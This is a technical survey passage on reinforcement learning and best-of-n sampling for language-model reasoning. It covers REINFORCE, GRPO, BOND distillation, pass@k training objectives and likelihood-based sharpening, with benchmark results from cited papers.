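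In its simplest form, reinforcement learning takes the same steps as these methods. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum of π(y)v(y) over all responses. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights so that a quantity rises fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), the gradient of the average reward is

the average of v(y)∇log π(y) over responses drawn from π.

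This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the basic algorithm that follows it. A wrong response has v(y) = 0 and contributes nothing, while a correct one contributes ∇log π(y), as it would in supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of its examples. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the policy gradient is 2/8 of the fine-tuning gradient averaged over those two. So a REINFORCE step on fresh samples, with a 0/1 reward and no baseline, is a fine-tuning step on the correct responses.

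Zelikman and colleagues pointed this out for STaR. The method doesn't follow the gradient exactly, because it takes only the most probable tokens and makes several updates on the same data. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, likewise writes the gradient of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a coefficient of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones.

The two procedures differ after the first step. Fine-tuning for many steps on a fixed set moves the model toward the proportions of responses in that set, which on average match those of the filtered model. REINFORCE has no such target because it draws new samples from the changed model. It keeps raising the probability of common correct responses relative to rare ones, as in the simple case without a KL penalty.

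### What GRPO adds

GRPO uses its advantages as the coefficients. In a group of eight rollouts with one correct, REINFORCE gives the correct rollout a coefficient of 1 and the others 0, while GRPO gives the correct one +2.65 and the others −0.38. With four correct rollouts, GRPO gives each correct one +1 and each incorrect one −1, so it reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when correct rollouts are rare.

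GRPO subtracts the group mean as a baseline. Subtracting a constant baseline does not change the average gradient. Because probabilities always sum to 1, ∇log π(y) averages to zero over all responses, and so does any constant multiple of it. GRPO's mean includes the rollout being scored, but by itself this only shrinks the average gradient, to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight. The baseline reduces noise. If all eight rollouts are correct, REINFORCE without a baseline still makes them more probable, and makes correct responses that the model didn't draw less probable. GRPO leaves the model unchanged in this case because every reward equals the group mean.

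*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these additions help by comparing several algorithms with RAFT, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that continues from the current model. RAFT++, an improved version, corrects for samples drawn from a slightly older model and limits the size of each update. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. The percentages below are single-attempt accuracies averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

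| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ trains only on correct answers and scores within a point of GRPO on both models. Differences this small may be noise, since in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the same rejection-sampling recipe scored 42.9% on hard problems with one random seed and 37.0% with another. The comparison between RAFT++ and GRPO is good evidence that filtered fine-tuning achieves most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, but not that either method is better.

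RAFT++ and GRPO differ more clearly in their training curves. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ model, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, had fallen much faster, so later rounds had less variety to select from.

Xiong and colleagues also added GRPO's components to REINFORCE one at a time, using the Llama model. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. The largest improvement came from skipping prompts on which every rollout was wrong. With rewards of +1 and −1, REINFORCE lowers the probability of every response to such a prompt but provides no example of a correct one. GRPO skips these prompts automatically, because every response to them has an advantage of zero.

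### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues did the opposite of rejection sampling by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its wrong responses less probable. On MATH, pass@1 rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to GRPO's 76.3%, while pass@256 stayed at the base model's 96.9%. Training only on correct responses raised pass@1 to 74.1% but lowered pass@256 to 91.2%. GRPO's pass@256 was 95.5%.

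The contrast is surprising because the two objectives have the same gradient on average. The probabilities of success and failure sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. The difference must come from how training departs from the exact gradient, such as by using a small number of samples and making several updates on each batch.

A model might have three possible next tokens. Token A has probability 0.3 and token B has 0.2, and both lead to a correct answer. Token C has probability 0.5 and leads to a wrong one. When the model draws C, learning from the error changes the scores of A, B and C in proportion to +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5, so both good tokens gain. When it draws A, learning from the success changes them by +0.7, −0.2 and −0.5, so B's score falls even though B also leads to a correct answer. Averaged over all draws, learning only from errors and learning only from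 successes both give +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25. But with only a few samples, learning from successes raises whichever good token the model happens to draw at the other's expense, which makes that token more likely to be drawn again.

To fix this, Zhu and colleagues kept both signals but gave correct responses a tenth of the weight. On MATH, this matched the best pass@1, 76.6%, and reached a pass@256 of 96.7%. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, it solved 56.7% within 256 attempts, compared with 50.0% for GRPO and 46.7% for the base model. The lead over GRPO is only two problems.

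These results seem to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that prompts with only wrong rollouts harm training. Differences between the models may explain the conflict. Making a wrong response less likely shifts probability to other responses that were already likely. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solves 63% of MATH problems in one attempt, those are often correct. The Llama model averaged 13% on its benchmarks, so its alternatives were probably wrong too. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighting for models that already have strong relevant knowledge, which fits this explanation, but neither team tested it directly.

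A second experiment supports the view that such training mostly brings out existing ability. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Learning from wrong responses alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it had scored before this training with the mode turned on. Learning from correct responses alone did not improve its accuracy.

Wrong answers, all of which best-of-n would discard, also differ in how useful they are for training. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that during a critical phase of training, an additional wrong example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional correct one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses are more useful than random errors, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning for another model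 to learn from.

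## Can a model be trained to imitate best-of-n, or to work well with it?

Training a model to imitate best-of-n and training it to work well with best-of-n are opposite aims. Imitation means training the model to give in one response what best-of-n would have returned, so that the developer can stop sampling repeatedly. But a developer who plans to keep sampling, and has a verifier to pick the winner, wants the n responses to differ from each other so that at least one succeeds.

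### Best-of-n depends only on rank

With a right-or-wrong verifier, best-of-n is a mixture of the filtered model and the base model's wrong answers. Graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores, need a different description. Suppose a model has four equally likely responses, and we draw two and keep the better one. The best response is returned unless both draws miss it, so its probability is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. The others, in descending order of reward, have probabilities of 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. These probabilities depend only on the ranking of the rewards, so they are the same for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as for 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. The exponential tilt also depends on the size of the rewards, and with the second set it puts nearly all its probability on the top response unless the KL penalty is very strong.

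Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, derive the general formula. Let u(y) be the quantile of a response y, meaning the chance that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher than y does. If every individual response is very improbable, best-of-n multiplies the base probability of y by approximately

n · u(y)^(n − 1).

The exact formula replaces the leading n with a factor between 1 and n to account for drawing the same response more than once. With n = 16, only responses above the 83rd percentile become more likely. The top response becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and the median response about 2,000 times less likely.

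If the reward is the logarithm of a response's quantile, r = log u(y), and β = 1/(n − 1), the tilt's factor e^(r/β) becomes u(y)^(n − 1). Best-of-16 is therefore the optimum of the usual penalized objective with this reward and β = 1/15. The logarithm is steepest at low quantiles, so moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to the reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.7. Best-of-n therefore does more to filter out bad responses than to favor exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit than a raw reward-model score.

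### Putting best-of-n into one sample

BOND (best-of-n distillation) trains the model to match the best-of-n distribution. The forward and reverse KL divergences lead to different training steps. To reduce the forward KL, the algorithm draws n responses from the base model and fine-tunes on the best one. To reduce the reverse KL, it draws a response from the model being trained, estimates its quantile by comparing it with samples from the base model, and takes a policy-gradient step with a reward based on that quantile. The reverse KL to the filtered model was infinite, but this one is finite because best-of-n returns even the worst response if all n draws produce it.

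BOND minimizes a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. Sessa and colleagues tested it on a model that summarizes news articles, with n = 4, 8 and 16, using 16 base samples per article to estimate the quantiles. With equal weights, the trained model came close to best-of-n on both divergences. With the forward KL alone, its summaries ranked lower.

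Large values of n make the method sensitive to errors in the estimated quantile, because it raises that estimate to the power n − 1. If a response's true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the target probability is too high by a factor of 2.3 when n = 16, and by a factor of nearly a thousand when n = 128. A large n also requires more samples for each fine-tuning example. Iterating with a small n, as in expert iteration, remedies both problems. If the model imitates best-of-two perfectly in each round, ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

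The practical version, J-BOND, keeps a second copy of the model, called the anchor, which trails the one in training. For each prompt, the anchor generates two responses and the current model generates one. J-BOND fine-tunes the current model on the better of the anchor's two responses. It also gives the current model's response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. The number 16 was chosen so that a response of median quality has an expected reward equal to the logarithm of its quantile. Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5. After each step, the anchor's weights move slightly toward the current model's, by 2% in the main experiment.

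A perfect copy of best-of-16 would get the full gain from a single sample, at a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats from the base model when all rewards differ. Each further doubling of n would add at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Ideal best-of-two rounds, each of which doubles n, would therefore raise the divergence almost linearly with the number of rounds, and the training curves for Gemma 7B show a linear rise. At a given divergence, J-BOND earned more reward than REINFORCE at any of the four penalty strengths tested. Its best checkpoint also scored higher on standard tests, for example 54.2% against 45.4% on GSM8K and 28.0% against 26.8% on MATH.

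Those comparisons are between two trained models. Sessa and colleagues plot reward and divergence but do not state what share of the best-of-n gain a single sample keeps. An experiment run for a different purpose gives a rough figure. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on MATH and raised its single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%. Before this training, the model reached 26.8% when a learned verifier chose among 32 samples, so one sample from the trained model kept about four fifths of that gain. A perfect verifier choosing among 32 samples would have reached 60.0%, and one sample from the trained model kept only about a tenth of that larger gain.

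Two related methods have the same target as BOND and differ mainly in how they approach it. Variational best-of-n, by Amini and colleagues, uses only the reverse KL and requires a fixed n. BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, fine-tunes on the best of the n responses and also trains on pairs of the best and worst, raising the probability of the best relative to the worst, so it makes some use of a sample that best-of-n would discard. Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with variational best-of-n for values of n from 4 to 512 and found that J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given divergence. But they tested a modified version of variational best-of-n, replacing its quantile estimates with their own two-sample shortcut because the original needs too many samples per prompt for a large training set.

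### Training a model that will be sampled again

On a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating with respect to the network's weights gives

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · ∇p.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the chance that k − 1 samples all fail. A correct sample changes the outcome only if the other k − 1 are all wrong. When k = 1, the whole factor equals 1, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient.

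They also show that GRPO, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, in effect maximizes 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the three objectives weight problems differently:

| Objective | Weight on ∇p at p = 0.01 | Weight on ∇p at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 |
| pass@16 | 13.8 | 0.0005 |

The weights understate how strongly training normally favors problems the model solves about half the time, since ∇p is itself small when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose each problem had its own logit. A small change in the logit would change p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. Under the pass@1 objective, the gradient on the logit is therefore about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. With GRPO the ratio is about 5. With pass@16 the gradient is instead about 1,100 times as large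 at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5. For pass@k, it is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), which is one half for k = 1 and about 6% for k = 16.

The new weight makes a correct answer count for more when the model samples one, but it does not help the model find one. At p = 0.01, a group of 16 rollouts contains a correct answer only 15% of the time.

On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@k have the same optimum, which is to be right every time. They conflict when doing better on some problems means doing worse on others. Suppose a model can use two methods, and the wording of a problem doesn't indicate which will work. The first solves 60% of problems and the second solves the other 40%. Always choosing the first gives a pass@1 of 60%, and pass@2 is also 60% because the second attempt uses the same method. Choosing the first method 60% of the time and the second 40% lowers pass@1 to 52% but raises pass@2 to 76%,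 so this policy is better for someone who will draw two responses and can check them.

### What happens at pass@1 and pass@k

In Chow and colleagues' inference-aware fine-tuning, the model generates a group of responses during training, a verifier selects one, and the reward depends on the selected response. In one version, the verifier is the same learned model that will select responses after training. This version produced the gain in single-sample accuracy described above. It also raised best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%, but did not raise pass@32 significantly. In another version, the verifier uses the true answer to select a response. This raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, while best-of-32 accuracy with the learned verifier improved less.

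Among the 32 samples, 67% of the problems had at least one correct answer, but the best result with the learned verifier was below one third. A model trained for pass@k is of limited use to someone who cannot recognize the right answer. It is better suited to programming, where users can identify correct answers with unit tests. On HumanEval, the 164 programming problems first used for Codex, Chow and colleagues raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, a gain of nine problems, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%, a loss of three.

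In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) worked with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They credit each response with the amount by which it raises its group's highest reward. With a right-or-wrong verifier, this credit is zero unless exactly one response is correct. In groups of eight, that happens 39% of the time when each response has a 0.125 chance of being correct, but only 3% of the time when the chance is 0.5. As a result, much of the sampling on moderately easy problems produces no update.

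A second version subtracts the group's average credit from each response's credit, which reduces noise and gives the failed responses negative scores. Tang and colleagues describe it as biased, but for groups of eight its expected update is simply the gradient of pass@7. They trained on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and obtained these results on its test problems:

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
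|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ordinary | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| PPO, ordinary | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| PPO, pass@8 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PPO, pass@7 version | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

Training for about eight samples also raised pass@100 by 10 to 15 points, but it lowered pass@1 by 2 to 6 points. The loss varied between test sets. On the hard problems of TACO, another programming benchmark, the pass@8 policy gradient lowered pass@1 by only 0.3 points and raised pass@100 by 6. On the CodeContests validation problems, the pass@7 version of PPO beat ordinary PPO even at a single attempt, 21.6% to 20.0%.

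The specialized method lost its advantage over ordinary training, even on pass@4, when the problems were too easy. The 70-billion-parameter model already had a pass@4 of about 90% on the MATH training problems, and groups with exactly one correct response were rare.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reduces this waste with a method called PKPO, which draws more than k rollouts and averages the pass@k gradient over every subset of size k. With 16 rollouts and k = 8, a correct rollout gets a reward of 0.5. A wrong one gets 0.5 times the chance that seven rollouts picked at random from the other 15 include a correct one. The gap between the two rewards is 0.27 if one rollout in the group is correct, 0.026 if four are, and less than 0.0001 if eight are. The gap shrinks as the problem gets easier, but it doesn't drop to zero at the second success.

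They compared ordinary training (k = 1) with k = 8 on two models and three kinds of task. For programming, they tested on HumanEval after training on a different set of problems. The third task was an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles require inferring a rule from a few examples.

| Model and task | pass@1, k = 1 (%) | pass@1, k = 8 (%) | pass@16, k = 1 (%) | pass@16, k = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
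| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, training with k = 8 lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. On the puzzles, where ordinary training stalled, it improved both by a wide margin. Over the whole run, Gemma found a correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles with k = 1, compared with 84% with k = 8.

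Small differences in these results deserve some caution. After ordinary training, Llama's HumanEval score rose by 0.07 points between one sample and two, but by 1.8 points between two samples and four. For a fixed model, each additional sample can add no more than the one before it, so the second increase should have been at most 0.14 points. Noise could explain the discrepancy, which is about as large as the smallest loss of pass@1 in the table.

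### When answers can be partly right

A program may pass some of its tests and fail others, so its reward can be the share of tests it passes. For graded rewards like this, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the average of the highest reward among k samples. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) used max@k with this reward to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 CodeContests problems.

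Graded rewards made a large difference even without max@k. When ordinary GRPO rewarded only programs that passed every test, pass@1 fell from 21.1% to 9.2%, and pass@128 from 54.1% to 22.7%. With graded rewards, pass@1 rose to 25.7% and pass@128 fell only slightly, to 51.6%. If nearly all the responses in a group fail, an all-or-nothing reward seldom distinguishes between them.

Standard training makes several updates on each batch of rollouts. After the first update, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated model, so the algorithm must reweight each one by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. For a set of k rollouts, the algorithm must multiply k such ratios, and there are too many sets to do this exactly. Bagirov and colleagues use an approximation that holds when all the ratios are close to 1.

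| Training | CodeContests max@1 (%) | CodeContests max@128 (%) | LiveCodeBench max@1 (%) | LiveCodeBench max@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, one pass through the data | 40.1 | 70.1 | 34.3 | 60.8 |
| GRPO, four passes | 40.4 | 70.3 | 34.7 | 62.7 |
| PKPO estimator, one pass | 38.5 | 64.7 | 33.3 | 53.0 |
| max@k with the correction, one pass | 37.0 | 71.8 | 33.8 | 61.6 |

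On CodeContests, the corrected max@k method scored highest with 128 samples, but it beat ordinary GRPO by less than 2 points and scored 3 points lower with a single sample. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, four passes of ordinary GRPO beat it on both measures.

The result for the PKPO estimator is more troubling for this family of methods. On all five benchmarks that Bagirov and colleagues used, PKPO raised max@1 but left max@128 below the untrained model's. One expects this pattern from ordinary training, and PKPO was designed to prevent it. When they kept the same objective but replaced PKPO's baseline with GRPO's usual standardization, max@128 was higher on every benchmark, by 19 points on one. The details of the estimator can matter as much as the objective, so an objective that favors many samples does not guarantee a model that does well with them.

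### A diagnostic or a goal?

There is a case for measuring pass@k without training on it. On any one problem, the pass@k gradient differs from the ordinary gradient only in length, so it adds no information about how to solve the problem. It is nearly zero once the problem is moderately easy, even though a user who draws one sample would still benefit from more training on it, and it provides no signal when every rollout fails. On this view, a fall in pass@k is a useful sign that the model has lost variety, but the developer should address the loss by other means, such as giving correct responses less weight relative to wrong ones, as Zhu and colleagues did.

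The argument is sound for one problem but leaves out what happens across many problems over a long run. A network's weights can only change so much in a given number of steps, and problems with longer gradients get more of that change. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.1 on a hard problem, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success 81% of the time instead of 15%, so ordinary training has a success to learn from much more often. This would explain why training with k = 8 raised Gemma's pass@1 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles more than tenfold. Walder and Karkhanis also suggest better exploration as the likely cause, but they did not isolate it.

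The same reasoning suggests starting with a large k and reducing it later. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and with k = 1 afterwards. The resulting model had a higher pass@k than the ordinarily trained one at every k above 1, with no loss of pass@1. They write in the abstract that annealing k boosts both measures, but in the detailed account they claim only that pass@1 did not suffer. So the annealing experiment shows that training for pass@k need not lower pass@1, and the puzzle results are the better evidence that it can improve pass@1. Those results come from two fairly small models on tasks where ordinary training had almost completely failed. There is little reason to expect the same benefit where ordinary training already works, as it did for the 70-billion-parameter model on MATH.

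### How k decides what training amortizes

Plain policy-gradient training is the case k = 1, and GRPO is a reweighted variant of it. If training raises a problem's success rate p from 0.3 to 0.9, the k = 1 objective rises by 60 points. Someone who draws 16 samples and can check them gains only 0.3 points, because at p = 0.3 at least one of the 16 already succeeds 99.7% of the time. Raising p from 0.0001 to 0.1 adds only 10 points at k = 1, but it raises the chance that at least one of 16 samples succeeds from almost zero to 81%. Without the training, reaching 81% would take about 17,000 samples.

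Training for k = 16 thus amortizes the search beyond the first 16 samples, but the model must still draw those 16 at every query. In BOND, by contrast, a larger n moves more of the search into the weights. Which approach makes sense depends on whether the user can check the responses.

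## When does a base model know enough to be sharpened?

Best-of-n selects among samples by score, and in most of the methods so far that score comes from a verifier or a reward model. Huang and colleagues studied what a model can gain when the only scores are its own. Training on these scores cannot create information, so any gain must come from better use of what the model already contains.

### Judging can be easier than generating

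Their explanation is that, for many problems, checking a solution takes less computation than finding one. Computing the probability of a given response from a language model only requires multiplying its token probabilities. Finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Sampling may therefore rarely produce a model's most likely response.

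Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, can miss the most likely complete response. Suppose a response can open in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single response. Opening B has probability 0.6 and leads to two responses, each with an overall probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding chooses B, although the most likely complete response begins with A.

Huang and colleagues call a score computed from the base model alone a self-reward, and use "sharpening" for any process that moves the model toward responses with a high self-reward. Their theory uses the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole response:

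r(y) = log π₀(y | x).

This "maximum-likelihood sharpening" targets the base model's most likely response to each prompt, y*(x). A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Greedy decoding is certain to find y*(x) once that probability exceeds one half, so training only needs to bring δ below one half.

The definition does not mention correctness. The theory concerns how to reach likely responses, and only experiments can show whether those responses are right.

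### How many samples sharpening needs

A response with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear for the first time. The coverage coefficient averages this waiting time over prompts:

C = average over prompts of 1/π₀(y*(x) | x).

If the most likely responses to two prompts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, then C = (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, so a few badly covered prompts can dominate the average.

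The basic algorithm draws N responses to each of n prompts, keeps the most likely response to each, and fine-tunes on the results. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants, this succeeds with

n ≈ log|Π| / (δε) prompts and N ≈ (C/ε) log(1/δ) responses per prompt,

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. The total number of samples is the product,

C · log|Π| · log(1/δ) / (δε²).

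Halving ε, the tolerated share of failures, therefore quadruples the number of responses required. One factor of 1/ε is usual when learning a rule from examples. The other comes from the hard prompts. If the average waiting time is C, at most a fraction ε of prompts can have a waiting time above C/ε, so drawing somewhat more than C/ε responses per prompt finds the most likely response on nearly all the other prompts.

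Huang and colleagues construct families of models for which any algorithm needs at least about C · log|Π|/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor, if it draws the same number of responses to each prompt and sees only those responses and their probabilities. With δ held constant, fine-tuning on best-of-N matches this lower bound, so no algorithm of this type can do much better in the worst case.

The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the best-of-N distribution, but it may not be able to, as Dymetman's toy models showed for the filtered model. Huang and colleagues also distinguish the parallel work of drawing many responses, which fine-tuning on best-of-N amortizes, from the serial work of writing out a long chain of reasoning, which it does not. Other research indicates that training cannot amortize this serial work.

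For long responses, C can be enormous. Even if every token of the most likely response had a probability of 0.95, a 500-token response would turn up about once in 140 billion draws. The researchers therefore extend their results to a looser target that includes responses nearly as likely as the best one, which requires much less coverage.

### Two ways around the limit

The first is to vary the number of draws. Few prompts need as many as C/ε draws, and the average needed is only C. Huang and colleagues show that adapting the number to the prompt reduces the total from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, or by a factor of about 20 at ε = 0.05. The probabilities of the sampled responses help to decide when to stop. After a response with probability 0.1 appears, thirty more draws would miss a more likely one less than 5% of the time.

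The second is deliberate exploration, which uses reinforcement learning with log π₀ as the reward. The algorithm draws responses from both the base model and the model in training, and adds a bonus for responses it has little data on. The bound on the number of samples then depends on how hard the family of models is to explore, and no longer on C. For a simple family with d adjustable parameters, the number of samples grows only polynomially in d, while C can grow exponentially.

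That result holds only if the most likely response beats every other by a fixed margin, because otherwise their rewards are nearly the same. The researchers also call their example stylized, since anyone who knew the model's parameters could sharpen it by multiplying them all by a constant. The example proves that sharpening can work despite poor coverage, but not that exploration would make it work in a large neural network.

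### Best-of-50 without an answer key

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on seven models and six tasks covering mathematics, logical deduction, and college biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they drew 50 responses and returned the one with the highest log-probability. This method beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. The improvement over greedy decoding was less consistent, though every model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved. Most of the gain usually came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

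In some cases, drawing more samples lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak at the task for its likelihoods to be informative or because selecting by likelihood favored short responses. Short responses tend to be more likely because their likelihood is a product of fewer probabilities, but they leave no room for reasoning.

The researchers then trained the models to reproduce the gain from best-of-50 sampling, using four model-task pairs where it had looked promising. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on logical deduction and 2% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B's rose by 9% on MATH. These gains are relative to the original model's greedy decoding, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. The trained models used only one random sample per question, so training had amortized at least part of the search. These gains are probably overstated, because they come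 from the best checkpoint of each run.

Huang and colleagues also report that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in every combination they examined. This comparison pools different questions, so it is weaker evidence than the best-of-50 results, where the choice is always among responses to the same question. Easy questions tend to produce likely, correct responses and hard ones unlikely, wrong responses, so the same pattern could appear even if likelihood were useless for choosing between two responses to one question.

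### What carries over to training with a verifier

A self-reward comes from the model itself rather than from an external correctness check. If the model's most likely response is wrong, perfect sharpening makes it give a wrong response every time, even where perfect outcome-reward training would make it always correct. The theorems of Huang and colleagues therefore do not prove anything about how accurate RLVR can become.

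The reasoning about coverage carries over to RLVR. With a right-or-wrong verifier, the expected number of draws needed to get a correct response is 1/p, where p is the total probability of all correct responses. This is usually far fewer than the number needed to get one particular response. At p = 0.3, a correct response turns up after about three draws, even if each correct response has a probability of one in billions. When p is tiny, sampling finds nothing to reinforce, as happened in some of Qu's experiments. The worst-case limit carries over less directly, because RLVR samples from a changing model and training on one prompt can raise p on another.

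*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) compares best-of-n, without training, to other parallel methods, which draw every response from the same unchanged prompt. With an accurate reward and a success rate of p, best-of-n needs about log(1/ε)/p draws to reduce its failure rate to ε. In the worst case, any parallel method needs at least about (1 − ε)/p. At p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, these are about 300 and 95 draws, so best-of-n is within a modest factor of optimal. With a flawed reward model, its worst-case loss grows with the square root of n. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that discarding rare answers before choosing by reward prevents this growth.

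Methods that put earlier responses back into the prompt can outperform parallel sampling. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) assume that a model has learned from several kinds of writers. If a tenth of its training text comes from careful writers, who solve a certain problem one time in ten, and nobody else ever solves it, the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If the prompt already contains enough responses in the careful style, the model continues in that style and its success rate approaches one in ten. Yu and colleagues report that their method, which adds only highly rewarded responses to the prompt, beat best-of-n across a range of benchmarks. Best-of-n is thus near-optimal only while the distribution being sampled stays fixed.

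### Sharpening without training

When the reward is log π₀(y), the optimum of the KL-penalized objective is proportional to

π₀(y)^α, with α = 1 + 1/β.

This is called the power distribution. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample from it approximately without changing the model, using α = 4 in their main experiments.

Raising the probability of each complete response to the fourth power differs from the more common low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales before drawing each token. In the example with two openings, low-temperature sampling with the same exponent gives A a probability of only 16%, because B is the more likely opening. The power distribution gives A a probability of 61%, because A leads to the most likely complete response.

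Karan and Du's sampler writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it makes ten attempts at revision. In each, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts the new version with probability

min{1, (π₀(new)/π₀(old))^α · q(old)/q(new)},

where q is the chance of proposing one version when starting from the other. Run for long enough, this procedure converges to the power distribution. It uses no verifier and no answer key.

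They compared it with GRPO trained on MATH. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and on HumanEval.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
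| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement over the base model, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and needs no extra compute. Power sampling's wins on HumanEval are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since these GRPO runs trained only on mathematics, and the Phi run barely improved even on mathematics.

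Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, and this overhead recurs with every query. Later samplers reduce it. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions on the few places where the model is most uncertain, which is where the power distribution mainly differs from the base model. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many drafts in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

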